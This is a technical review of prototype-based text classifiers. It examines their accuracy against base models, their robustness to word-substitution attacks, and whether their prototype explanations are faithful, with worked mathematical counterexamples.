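The better the base model does, the less ProtoLens adds. Part of this is unavoidable, since a base accuracy of 96.1% leaves less room for improvement than one of 84.6%. The same pattern would also appear if MPNet was poorly trained on some datasets and ProtoLens only recovered the accuracy a well-trained base model would have reached.

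### Two classes and many

Wen and colleagues put a network with two hidden layers on top of each base model and averaged five runs. On their three two-class datasets, GAProtoNet with four attention heads stayed within half a percentage point of the base model's accuracy with all three encoders and was slightly ahead in eight of the nine comparisons. On IMDb with RoBERTa-large, it scored 96.53% and the base model scored 96.38%, a difference of about 37 reviews in 25,000, or roughly one standard error.

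The results are more mixed on tasks with more classes. On tweets with four emotions, GAProtoNet gained 1.1 points with XLNet and lost 1.4 with DistilBERT. On Yahoo questions with ten topics, it lost 1.7 points with each of the larger encoders, falling from 75.46% to 73.79% with RoBERTa-large and from 75.80% to 74.12% with XLNet. With a single attention head, the loss with RoBERTa-large was 3.2 points. Wen and colleagues call the ten-class results comparable to those of the base models. They do not report variation between runs, so it is hard to judge how reliable these losses are, although they were nearly the same with both larger encoders.

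*ProtoSiTex* reports a broader test, comparing each of six encoders with and without the prototype network on three datasets. The hotel reviews are the hardest dataset because a review can have any combination of eight labels, such as cleanliness or staff. The table gives macro-F1 for the hotel reviews and accuracy for the other two datasets, with the base model first.

| Encoder | Hotel reviews, macro-F1 | IMDb, accuracy | Tweets, accuracy |
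|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 87.23 → 87.22 | 96.34 → 96.57 | 83.18 → 84.17 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 83.06 → 81.33 | 93.67 → 93.70 | 81.91 → 83.11 |
| ELECTRA | 86.78 → 84.46 | 95.07 → 95.10 | 81.14 → 81.28 |
| XLNet | 86.95 → 83.87 | 94.68 → 94.90 | 77.20 → 77.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.34 → 76.81 | 96.33 → 96.47 | 78.68 → 78.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.14 → 78.52 | 96.72 → 96.89 | 82.69 → 83.81 |

The prototypes make almost no difference on IMDb and help slightly on the tweets. On the hotel reviews, they lower macro-F1 by 1.7 to 5.6 points for five of the six encoders, even though ProtoSiTex can also learn from labels for individual parts of sentences there. The exception is RoBERTa-large, the network's standard encoder. The researchers may have tuned their settings for it and reused them for the others. If so, a developer who switches encoders will probably need to tune them again.

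Comparisons with older prototype networks are much less reliable than those with base models, because the encoders often don't match. Wen and colleagues retrained ProtoTEx and got 92.39% on IMDb, 4.14 points less than GAProtoNet with RoBERTa-large. They suggest that attention works better than a distance measure, but RoBERTa-large without prototypes already scores 3.99 points higher than ProtoTEx.

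Wen and colleagues don't state which encoder they used for this version of ProtoTEx. On Yelp it scored 93.07%, four points lower than an ordinary DistilBERT. If the encoder was BART-large, this result would contradict the parity with the base model that Das and colleagues found, so a smaller encoder or poor training seems more likely. The accuracy reported for IMDb is also inconsistent with the recall of 93.21 and F1 of 91.36, which would imply about 91.2% on a balanced test set.

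*ProtoSiTex* reports the same scores, to two decimal places, for ProtoTEx and three other prototype networks on IMDb and on the tweets. The researchers apparently copied them, so the second table does not independently confirm the first.

### Newer encoders and prompted language models

*ProtoSiTex* reports mostly lower accuracy for newer encoders than for RoBERTa-large, which dates from 2019. ModernBERT-Large, a redesigned encoder from 2024, scored 96.08% on IMDb and 77.76% on the tweets as a base model, both lower than RoBERTa-large. NeoBERT, another recent design, scored lower than RoBERTa-large on all three datasets.

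ProtoSiTex's lead over large language models depends on the task. On IMDb, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.79% and GPT-5-nano 95.95%, both less than a point below ProtoSiTex. On the hotel reviews, their macro-F1 scores were only 78.35 and 76.33, against 87.22 for ProtoSiTex. Both were small, inexpensive models at release, and much stronger ones exist now, so these gaps don't show the limit of what prompting can do.

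Sourati and colleagues found a similar split with GPT-4o. It was 99.4% accurate on IMDb but only 68.4% accurate on DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia articles in nine categories, where the fine-tuned encoders all exceeded 90%. The prompt named the categories but gave no examples. One category, "UnitOfWork", includes court cases, which is hard to infer from the name. A fine-tuned encoder learns such conventions from the training labels, with or without prototypes, so its higher accuracy than a prompted model doesn't show that the prototype layer improves accuracy.

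### Resistance to altered texts

A classifier can be accurate on ordinary texts and still fail when someone changes a few letters or words. Sourati and colleagues tested whether prototypes help, using five programs that alter a text until the classifier changes its answer:

- TextFooler and PWWS replace influential words with synonyms.
- BAE masks words and lets BERT propose replacements or additions.
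- DeepWordBug alters individual characters.
- TextBugger combines misspellings with similar words.

The base models used the same three encoders as the prototype versions, also with all but the last layer frozen. This meets the condition that both train the same layers, but it may lower the accuracy of the base models, which people routinely fine-tune in full.

The first test attacks each classifier directly. The attack success rate is the percentage of attacks that turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so lower is better. The table shows some of the results, first with the best settings for the prototype version and then averaged over all its settings.

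| Attack, dataset and encoder | Base model | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, IMDb, BART | 100.0 | 73.1 | 88.5 |
| PWWS, IMDb, BERT | 99.9 | 79.7 | 91.3 |
| DeepWordBug, AG News, ELECTRA | 89.5 | 34.9 | 50.4 |
| TextBugger, DBPedia, ELECTRA | 42.3 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| BAE, AG News, BERT | 17.0 | 7.7 | 14.0 |

With the best settings, the prototype version resisted attacks better than the base model in all 45 combinations of attack, dataset and encoder tested. Averaged over all settings, it did better in 44 and tied in one. Most attacks on film reviews still succeeded against the prototype version.

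For the second test, which uses fixed perturbations, Sourati and colleagues collected altered texts that had fooled three other fine-tuned models and measured how many each classifier labelled correctly. With the best settings, the prototype versions won 93.7% of comparisons with the base models, but on average they won only 31.2%. For BART on IMDb reviews altered by TextFooler, accuracy was 87.6% for the base model, 90.4% for the best prototype version and 78.3% for the average prototype version.

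Neither the best score nor the average is a fair summary. The search covered 270 combinations of settings: five numbers of prototypes, two distance measures and three values for each of three loss constants. The researchers picked the best combination by the same robustness score they reported. If 270 versions differed only by random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still score about 5.6 points above the average. The average is too low because it includes settings that no developer would choose, such as two prototypes for nine classes. A fair test would pick the settings by accuracy on ordinary validation texts and only then measure robustness.

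On average, the prototype versions have an advantage over the base model under direct attack but not under fixed perturbations, possibly because direct attacks rely on the classifier's output. Programs such as TextFooler find vulnerable words by measuring how the classifier's probabilities change. If a prototype head makes the probabilities less responsive, the program has less information to search with and fails more often, even though the classifier is no more stable. Fixed perturbations don't use feedback from the classifier under test, and there the typical prototype version was worse than the base model. This explanation fits the results but would need its own experiment, for instance running the attacks with a much larger search budget.

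The heads also differ in more than their use of prototypes. By the paper's counts, each prototype adds 393,216 parameters (512 × 768). This implies one vector for each of 512 token positions, so the prototype head apparently compares whole sequences of token vectors. Sixty-four such prototypes make a BERT model 23% larger.

Adversarial training, which adds altered texts to the training data, was a stronger defence than prototype layers. A base model trained this way beat the best prototype version in 71.2% of conditions. On DBPedia articles altered by PWWS, BART was 58.4% accurate by itself, 65.7% with prototypes and 89.7% with adversarial training. Unlike prototypes, adversarial training requires altered texts.

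In Sourati and colleagues' experiments, adding prototypes changed accuracy on the original texts by less than one percentage point on three datasets. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.0% with BART and from 83.9% to 77.8% with BERT, although they write that prototypes did not reduce accuracy. The reported rise from 87.6% to 98.5% with ELECTRA is most likely an error, because 98.5% is higher than any SST-2 result in Xie and colleagues' table, including those for much larger encoders.

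### Why parity is unsurprising

The linear layer of a fine-tuned two-class base model can be rewritten exactly as a pair of prototypes with squared distances, so a prototype classifier with the same encoder can make identical decisions. One should therefore expect equal accuracy by default. If accuracy drops, possible causes are the additional loss terms, projection, or training that fails to find a good solution.

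Fine-tuning makes it even easier to match the base model's accuracy, because the encoder adapts to whatever head is used. For example, Han and colleagues' detector of machine-written text was nearly as accurate with one prototype per class as with eight.

The choice of prototypes can have surprisingly little effect on accuracy, even when the encoder is frozen, as it almost certainly was in one experiment by Friedrich and colleagues. They replaced an influential negative prototype, a long complaint about customer service and safety, with a user-written sentence that was easier to understand: "They offer a bad service." Accuracy on Yelp was 93.64% before the change and 93.79% after.

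This reasoning also suggests where losses should occur. A frozen encoder can't compensate for badly placed prototypes, and Proto-Trex lost the most after projection. Tasks with many classes or labels leave more texts near a boundary, where small differences between heads can change the answer. On such tasks, GAProtoNet lost accuracy on Yahoo questions and ProtoSiTex lost macro-F1 on hotel reviews. On IMDb, where a good encoder is already right about 96% of the time, nearly every design with a strong, fine-tuned encoder stayed within a fraction of a point of the base model.

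Matching the base model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the prototypes have captured anything meaningful about the texts, since prototypes that merely restate a linear layer would match it too. A developer could measure the head's contribution more directly, and with little compute, by fine-tuning the base model, freezing its encoder, storing the embeddings and training both a prototype head and a linear head on them. Because the encoder could not adapt to either head, any difference in accuracy would come from the heads and their training.

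## Are the explanations faithful by design?

Designers of prototype layers justify them mainly by the explanations the layers provide. Das and colleagues write that "explanations derived by the prototypes are faithful by design". Xie and colleagues call proto-lm's explanations faithful because a user can observe exactly how much each prototype contributes to the output.

Both papers define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, following *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. For example, a network trained to imitate human explanations may write very plausible ones unrelated to how the classifier works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the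 definition and adds that researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect tests, which can disagree.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". Many researchers regarded attention weights as a built-in explanation of which words mattered until experiments cast doubt on that.

### The argument

The case for prototype layers has three premises:

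- The class scores depend on the text only through its similarities to the prototypes.
- Anyone can read off those similarities and the weights that multiply them.
- The displayed training texts convey what the prototypes are.

If all three are true, the explanation reflects the decision process.

The premises about the scores and about reading them off are correct for the head itself. Without a bias, the scores depend only on the similarities and weights, so a user who has all of them can recompute the decision by hand. A post hoc explanation does not guarantee that a user can recompute the decision from it.

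But the same two premises are also true of the base model, whose scores depend on the text only through the numbers of the embedding. A two-class base model is also equivalent to a pair of prototypes, which are easy to find. Let a·z + b be the difference between the model's positive and negative scores, and let c be any point on the boundary, where that difference is zero. Then place one prototype per class at:

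p₊ = c + a/4 and p₋ = c − a/4

With squared distances and a weight of −1 for each prototype's own class, the new score difference is:

‖z − p₋‖² − ‖z − p₊‖² = a·z + b

In the worked example, where the difference is (1, 4)·z − 3.5, choosing c = (1.5, 0.5) puts the prototypes at (1.75, 1.5) and (1.25, −0.5), while choosing c = (−2.5, 1.5) puts them at (−2.25, 2.5) and (−2.75, 0.5).

The argument for faithfulness has to depend on the displayed texts. If recomputing the scores were enough, this rewriting would make an opaque classifier transparent without changing anything it does.

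A large prototype layer doesn't filter much out of the embedding either. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, the distances to 1,025 prototypes in general position determine a point exactly, just as distances to a few landmarks fix a position on a map. The versions of proto-lm with 1,200 or 1,400 prototypes can therefore pass on all the information in a RoBERTa-large embedding, whether or not a reader could find it in the prototype texts.

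ProtoTEx and proto-lm also only label their prototypes with text, so the displayed text isn't quite what the network compares with the input. Projection solves that problem, but readers still have to guess which features of the text matter. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning faithful interpretations with their social attribution*, call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" for a related reason. They find that the causes people infer from highlighted words can differ from the highlight's actual role in the decision. Similarly, someone who sees the review about Mandalay might conclude that mentioning friends makes a review positive, although the network computed only a similarity between two vectors.

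*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) presents attacks that exploit the prototypes in image networks and argues that the prototype pictures give users a false sense of security.

### Different prototypes, identical decisions

In the earlier example, the review is at z = (2, 1), the positive prototype is at (2, 2), and the negative prototypes are at (0, 0) and (3, 0). If the negative prototypes move to (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) and all the weights stay the same, their squared distances from the review change from 5 and 2 to 0.5 and 6.5. Both pairs add up to 7, so the negative score is still −3.5 and the probability of "positive" is still 0.92.

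This works for every input. If the negative prototypes are p₂ and p₃, the negative score is:

−‖z‖² + (p₂ + p₃)·z − ½(‖p₂‖² + ‖p₃‖²)

The classifier's output depends on the two vectors only through their sum and the sum of their squared lengths. These are (3, 0) and 9 for both pairs. The same is true of any two points at opposite ends of a diameter of the circle with center (1.5, 0) and radius 1.5, so infinitely many pairs give classifiers that no test on inputs and outputs can tell apart.

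But the explanations are very different. With the original prototypes, the nearest prototype is positive, at a squared distance of 1, and the user sees a favourable review. After the change, the nearest prototype is negative, at a squared distance of 0.5, and the user sees a complaint next to a positive label. Any other review that is as close to that negative prototype also gets a positive label.

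Jacovi and Goldberg give a criterion that applies here, under which an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently although they make the same decisions. They derive it from an assumption in the literature that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. One can reject that assumption, because two programs can sort a list by different steps and always return the same result. A correct description of one program's steps would then be wrong for the other. A defender of prototype layers can likewise say that each explanation correctly reports the distances its own network computed.

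That defence works for the arithmetic, but it's much weaker as an answer to the user's usual questions of why this review got a positive label and what would have changed that. The two classifiers respond identically to every edit of the review, yet one explanation suggests that the review resembles praise and the other that it resembles a complaint.

A better reply is that the additional loss terms keep prototypes near real texts during training. Suppose the negative training reviews are at (0, 0) and (3, 0), and we compute R₁ and R₂ within the class, as ProtoTEx does. Both terms are zero with the original prototypes and 4.5 with the new ones, so they would steer training away from the new ones.

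However, the loss terms can't always distinguish between sets of prototypes that give the same scores. Suppose we add a third number to every embedding, positive for reviews about food and negative for reviews about service, and the classifier ignores it. The negative prototypes (0, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0) give every input the same scores as (1.5, 0, 1.5) and (1.5, 0, −1.5). If there are equally many negative reviews at each of these four points, both pairs have the same cross-entropy, an R₁ of 0 and an R₂ of 2.25. But with the first pair, the network's decisions would be explained by two complaints that don't differ in topic, and with the second, by a complaint about food and a complaint about service. Sep could distinguish the pairs, but ProtoTEx doesn't use it.

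Real embeddings leave much more room for different prototypes to produce the same decisions. ProtoTEx has 20 prototypes of 1,024 numbers each, or 20,480 numbers in total. With the weights fixed, keeping every decision the same imposes only 1,025 equations on those numbers, although the probabilities would change because ProtoTEx normalises its distances. R₁ and R₂ favour the solutions near training sentences, and projection would leave a finite number of candidates, but neither singles out one set of prototypes as the right one.

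Networks that invert the distance don't have this exact freedom. With exp(−d²), each prototype adds a bump centred on itself, so two networks can match on every input only if they have the same prototypes, apart from duplicates and prototypes that don't affect the decision. However, *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents a method for finding many different image networks of this family that are almost equally accurate. These networks can classify individual images differently, so they aren't a strict counterexample of the kind Jacovi and Goldberg describe. But they show that good accuracy doesn't determine which prototypes a network has.

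### Five prototypes out of twenty or a thousand

Even with a unique set of prototypes, users see only part of the calculation. In their user studies, Das and colleagues showed the top five of 20 prototypes and Xie and colleagues showed the top five of about 1,000, but the decision sums over all of them.

With squared distances, the part an explanation omits can decide the prediction. Li and colleagues observed this in their digit network. For each wrong class, some dissimilar prototype greatly lowers the score, so only the right class keeps a comparatively high one. Das and colleagues nevertheless describe the closest prototypes as the most influential.

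ProtoTEx has only one negative prototype, so any list of five prototypes contains at least four propaganda prototypes. Even when the network classifies a sentence as not propaganda, most of the evidence shown comes from the propaganda class.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows how an incomplete list can mislead, using an invented image classifier with five prototypes for two species of penguin. The table gives the weights for each species.

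| Prototype | Emperor weight | Royal weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The royal beak is the most similar prototype for both images, with a similarity of 8, so an explanation that shows only one prototype would be "It has a royal beak" for both. But both images score 115 for royal, while image A scores 47 for emperor and image B scores 137, so A is classified as royal and B as emperor.

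Soria and colleagues then ask how many of the top prototypes a user must see before the decision is certain. They let every hidden similarity range from zero to the lowest one shown, and check whether another class could still win. For image networks of Chen and colleagues' design, the average was 8.8 prototypes for handwritten digits, 24.9 for car models and 239.3 for bird species. Ten prototypes, the number usually shown, were too few on average for every dataset except the digits.

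These counts are worst cases, because they include combinations of similarities that real images may never produce. The calculation also applies to text. In the earlier example, a class has 500 equally weighted prototypes, and only five are close to the text. If the other class also has 500 prototypes and all of them are farther away, a list would need about 490 entries to guarantee the decision.

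The design of the linear layer makes a big difference here. In *Beyond L₂*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) compared several image networks and found that one whose linear layer had non-negative, mostly zero weights needed 18 prototypes on average for the bird species, against 314 for Chen and colleagues' design. Designers of text models could use the same kind of layer.

Counts like these also fit Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They expect that no explanation will ever be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies the model, and suggest asking whether it is faithful enough for a given task or input. The number of prototypes needed varies widely between inputs. For the car models, it averaged 12.3 when the network was right and 140.6 when it was wrong, so a short list is least adequate for errors, which users most need to understand.

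### Removing prototypes

Friedrich and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting the top prototype of ten for each film review and measuring accuracy again.

| Network | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, word-level | 84.57 | 49.91 |
| SBERT, whole-text | 80.05 | 69.66 |

They conclude that the prototypes contribute faithfully to the classification. The network isn't guessing, although the GPT-2 result looks as if it were. With two classes, removing prototypes either leaves a decision unchanged or reverses it, and reversing a wrong decision makes it right. Removal reversed between 41% and 59% of the correct decisions, depending on how many wrong ones became right.

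The same calculation for SBERT gives between 13% and 38%, so most of its correct decisions stay correct without the top prototype, which supposedly explains them. The explanation may still be right, because five favourable prototypes can support the same decision. Deleting a random prototype for comparison would have shown how much of the drop is specific to the top one.

Xie and colleagues removed larger shares of the prototypes, from 1% to 50%, by setting their weights to zero. They adapted two measures from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations that consist of passages from the input. Comprehensiveness is the relative drop in the predicted class's score when the chosen prototypes are removed. Sufficiency is the relative drop when only those prototypes are kept, so lower values are better. Comprehensiveness generally rose as they removed more of the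 most similar prototypes, and sufficiency generally fell as they kept more of them. Removing the least similar prototypes had little effect.

In a linear layer without a bias, these results follow almost automatically. The score is a sum of contributions, so removing a set A of prototypes lowers it by exactly what A contributed:

Comp(A) = (contribution of A) / (total score)

Suff(A) = 1 − Comp(A)

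The two measures therefore contain the same information, and comprehensiveness has to rise with the size of A as long as the contributions are positive. In the example with 500 prototypes per class, the five nearest have a comprehensiveness of 0.03 and a sufficiency of 0.97. They explain the prediction poorly, yet the network would still show comprehensiveness rising and sufficiency falling as A grows. The comprehensiveness of the five prototypes that users see would be the useful figure, but with 1,000 prototypes, even the smallest share in the experiment, 1%, is ten prototypes.

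These removals confirm that the head uses its prototypes, which the equations already guarantee, but they can't show whether the prototypes mean anything. If we placed ten prototypes at random in the embedding space and trained only the linear layer, removing the most important one would also change decisions. Deleting the largest of the 768 products in the base model would too, but that wouldn't be evidence that the base model explains itself. Each removal also starts from a finished embedding, so the result would be the same whatever in the text had produced that embedding.

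### Passages that people marked

In another test, which does begin with the text, Friedrich and colleagues used film reviews from the benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues, in which annotators had marked the passages that support the label. Removing these passages lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.22 with SBERT and by 0.12 with GPT-2. Keeping only these passages raised the probability by 0.08 with SBERT and lowered it by 0.02 with GPT-2. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the networks are generally faithful, because the human-marked passages agree with what the model uses internally.

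The test shows that the classifier reacts to passages that people consider relevant. But it doesn't involve the prototypes, and the base model might well get similar numbers. DeYoung and colleagues define comprehensiveness by removing the passages given as the model's explanation, so the result depends on that explanation. With passages chosen by people, the test instead measures the classifier's agreement with people. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against human labels in tests of faithfulness because an explanation should also be accurate when the model relies on something no person would mark.

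A further complication is that Friedrich and colleagues may have tested the classifiers on much longer texts than they trained them on. They dropped texts of more than 40 tokens from their datasets, but the benchmark's film reviews average 774 tokens.

The two tests also rank the networks differently. GPT-2 depends on its top prototype more than SBERT does, while SBERT depends more on the marked passages. The tests probably measure different things, since if both measured faithfulness, one of the rankings would have to be wrong.

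### Can people predict the model?

If an explanation conveys how a classifier works, people who read it should be able to predict the classifier's decisions. Das and colleagues asked crowdworkers to do this for 20 test sentences, showing them either the five examples from ProtoTEx or five random training sentences. The workers were right 50% of the time with the ProtoTEx examples and 43.3% of the time with the random ones. Das and colleagues put chance at 40%, because two of the five possible answers meant "propaganda", two meant "not propaganda" and one meant "no idea".

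However, they had chosen the sentences so that the model classified exactly half of them as propaganda. Someone who always answered "propaganda" would also have scored 50%. The two conditions differ because fewer workers had no idea with ProtoTEx examples (8%) than with random ones (23.3%). Among those who gave an answer, about 54% were right with ProtoTEx examples and 56% with random ones. The ProtoTEx examples made workers more willing to answer but apparently not more accurate.

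The workers did better when the model was right (57%) than when it was wrong (43%), as one would expect if they were partly judging the sentence rather than the model. With only 20 sentences, all of these differences could be due to chance.

Xie and colleagues got much higher figures for proto-lm. They used 50 examples from SST-2 and 50 from QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and had three workers predict the model's decision on each example. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. LIME, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation are post hoc methods that score the words of the input.

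| Explanation | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Random prototypes | 42.3 | 48.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 78.0 | 88.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| LIME | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| proto-lm prototypes | 90.0 | 92.0 |

The lead over LIME on SST-2 is about four of 150 judgements, which is well within chance. Both tasks are also easy for people. The best version of proto-lm is 97% accurate on SST-2, so a worker who ignored the explanations and judged each sentence correctly would match nearly all of its decisions.

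The low scores with random prototypes suggest that many workers relied on the examples. But the prototypes most similar to a favourable review are mostly favourable themselves, so they reveal the predicted class, and a worker can copy it without learning why the network chose it. A harder test would be to edit the review, for instance by replacing a complaint about the food with one about the service, and ask people whether the network's decision will change before showing them any new prototypes.

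## What the prototype layer leaves unexplained about the encoder

Changing a review's complaint about food to one about service moves the review's embedding, and a person has to know how it moves to predict how the model's output will change. The prototype layer contains no information about this movement, because it receives only the encoder's finished embedding.

### Where the explanation starts

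The prototypes and their weights explain why an embedding z led to a particular class, but not why the encoder gave the text that embedding. Suppose the network labels a review negative because its embedding is close to that of a review about a late table. The same similarity score could arise because both customers had to wait, both sound annoyed, both reviews are short, or both contain the word "never".

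In their list of proto-lm's limitations, Xie and colleagues concede that the network needs a language model to turn text into vectors, and that the opacity of that model limits how interpretable proto-lm can be.

Repairing the prototype head doesn't explain the encoder. In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) repaired the heads of three text designs, including ProtoTEx and proto-lm. The repaired heads rank prototypes by similarity times weight instead of similarity alone, allow only positive weights, and project every prototype onto a training text. The displayed texts now correspond exactly to the vectors in the calculation, but a prototype with the same large weight for every class can still rank first without affecting the decision. The repairs also lowered the accuracy of ProtoTEx with BART on RTE from 77.6% to 63.1%, although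 Koulogeorge and colleagues describe the losses as minor overall. They also repeat the concession that the underlying language model remains unexplained.

Soria and colleagues also start from the embedding when they compute formal guarantees for image networks. They find conditions on the embedding that are sufficient for the prediction, regardless of what in the image led the encoder to produce that embedding.

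### A prototype layer for any classifier

A simple construction shows how little the layer restricts the encoder. Take any classifier f, even one that decides by counting commas. For each class k, choose a training text that f assigns to k, and choose a point pₖ in the embedding space, different for every class. Then let the encoder send each text to the point of the class that f would choose:

E(x) = pₖ, where k = f(x)

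If we place one prototype at each of these points, the prototype layer reproduces f exactly, because every text is at distance zero from the prototype of its predicted class and further away from all others. For example, with two classes whose prototypes are 3 apart, and squared distances with weights of −1, the predicted class always gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁹), or more than 0.999.

The usual safeguards don't rule out this encoder. Each prototype is already the embedding of a real training text, so projection changes nothing. R₁ and R₂ are zero, and if f labels the training texts correctly, Clst is also zero and the cross-entropy is close to zero. A designer who wants several prototypes per class could spread each class over several nearby points, for example by text length, to satisfy a diversity penalty too.

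The prototype layer alone therefore doesn't limit which features of a text the classifier uses. A real transformer can't compute every possible f, and pretraining makes some features much easier to use than others, but those limits come from the encoder and also apply to the base model. The construction shows that high accuracy, low losses and exact projection are compatible with almost any reason for a decision. It doesn't show how often trained encoders rely on bad features.

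The construction doesn't apply directly to a frozen encoder, because its embeddings can't change to fit the prototypes. SBERT was trained on sentence meaning, which is some reason to expect its matches to reflect meaning, but a user could not learn about that training from the prototypes.

Baniecki and Biecek built something close to the construction, using image networks that recognise bird species. They trained ProtoViT, a prototype network with a transformer encoder, replaced its prototypes with the most similar patches from photographs of cars, and fine-tuned the network. The table shows average accuracy in percent over five runs.

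| Encoder | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.7 |

For one bird, the most important feature was the similarity between its eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4. That similarity is not a believable reason for naming a species, yet the network was nearly as accurate as before. A similar test for text would classify restaurant reviews using prototypes from unrelated text, such as software manuals. If accuracy hardly fell, the reviews that such a network normally displays would be less trustworthy as reasons for its classifications.

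### A header on every complaint

Suppose a company wants to separate complaints from praise. Complaints arrive through a web form that adds the line "Customer Care Form 7", while praise arrives by email without it. The encoder learns to rely on this line because the line's presence predicts the label perfectly.

A customer now uses the form to complain about a late parcel. The network labels the message a complaint and displays two training texts, one about a lost parcel and one about a broken lamp. Both are complaints, so the network seems to have matched them to the message by meaning. The header appears in all three texts, but most readers would skip it as boilerplate.

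We can compare this encoder with one that responds to meaning. Let h be 1 if a text has the header and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be 1 if the text complains and 0 if it praises. The header encoder produces the embedding (5h, c), and the content encoder produces (h, 5c). Each network has one prototype at the embedding of a complaint with the header and another at the embedding of praise without it. The table gives the squared distances to the complaint and praise prototypes, followed by the label.

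| Text | Header encoder | Content encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint with header | 0 and 26: complaint | 0 and 26: complaint |
| Praise without header | 26 and 0: praise | 26 and 0: praise |
| Complaint without header | 25 and 1: praise | 1 and 25: complaint |
| Praise with header | 1 and 25: complaint | 25 and 1: praise |

The two networks give the same labels, similarities and displayed examples on the kinds of text that occur in the company's data, so a test set from the same source can't reveal a difference between them. Removing prototypes can't either, because it only affects the steps after the encoder has produced the embedding.

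The developer can expose the difference by deleting the header from real complaints, adding it to real praise, and recording the labels and nearest prototypes. As a control, some texts should get an unrelated line of the same length, because any unfamiliar opening might shift the embedding. To design this experiment, the developer must already suspect the header.

Some IMDb film reviews contain a milder version of this cue, a rating such as "8/10" in the text. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a rating. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the predictions, and replacing each rating r with 10 − r changed 34%. Unlike a form header, a rating is a legitimate sign of the reviewer's opinion, but a classifier that depends on it may do worse on reviews without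 one.

The training reviews with the most influence on a prediction did not reveal this cue by themselves, but a statistical comparison did. For each test review, Pezeshkpour and colleagues took the training reviews with the most and least similar embeddings and trained a small classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words. In 99% of cases, a number from 1 to 10 was among the five most useful words for the classifier. The similar reviews contained the cue, but it became visible only when they were compared with dissimilar ones, which a prototype explanation normally leaves out.

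They also planted cues in film reviews, such as a neutral adjective inserted into the positive ones, and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students identified 3.7% of the cues from influential training reviews, 31.6% from highlighted words in the test review, and 47.0% from training reviews with the important words highlighted. Most gave up early when they saw only the training reviews. The study was small, and its training reviews were chosen by their estimated influence on the prediction rather than by distance. Still, the task is similar to using a prototype explanation, where users also have to work out for themselves what the texts have in common.

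### One point per class

Suppose that fine-tuning maps every complaint to one point and all praise to another. All complaints are then equally close to the complaint prototype, so thousands of training texts tie for nearest. The program might display the late parcel or the broken lamp, depending only on the order of the training file. Either text is an exact projection, since its embedding equals the prototype, but the user learns only the predicted class from it.

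Diversity penalties can't fix this by themselves. If the encoder maps all complaints to one point, two complaint prototypes separated by a distance of 1 can't both be within 0.4 of that point. A trained encoder could resolve the conflict by splitting the complaints into groups, but it doesn't have to split them by topic.

This is the extreme case of a known tendency. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes neural collapse, which occurs when training with cross-entropy continues long after the network fits its data. The embeddings of each class converge on their average, and the linear layer comes to choose the class with the nearest average. Balanced classes and consistent labels favour this outcome, but ordinary fine-tuning usually stops much earlier. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found that fine-tuning generally moved the groups of embeddings for different labels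 apart, which is a step towards neural collapse but not a collapse to single points.

Even partial collapse weakens the explanation. Suppose two class averages are 10 apart, and a prototype is at one of them. The nearest text is 0.05 away, and a typical text of the class is 0.1 away. If similarity is exp(−d²), where d is the distance to the prototype, these texts score 0.998 and 0.990. The nearest text is displayed because it is the best match, but almost any other text of the class would match nearly as well.

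A developer can check for this by comparing the displayed texts with random texts of the predicted class. If the similarities are nearly equal, the choice of text carries little information. The same control would improve the user test by Xie and colleagues, where the examples could help users just by revealing the predicted class.

### The experiments on bird images

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether ProtoPNet's similarity scores match human judgments. They argue that the explanations are interpretable only if image patches with similar embeddings also look similar to a person, and vice versa. If the scores and the person's judgments depend on different features, the person would have to interpret the embeddings, which the prototypes were meant to make unnecessary.

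One experiment used photographs of birds that the network identified correctly and a prototype that it had found in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. The pixels were then altered by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to see, to make the prototype match another part of the image better. In the published examples, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach with a high similarity score, and the network still named the right species.

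The test used 200 images per network, and an attempt succeeded if it moved at least one of the five most similar prototypes. The success rate was 99.5% with one encoder and 93.0% with another. Training on altered images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 points, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

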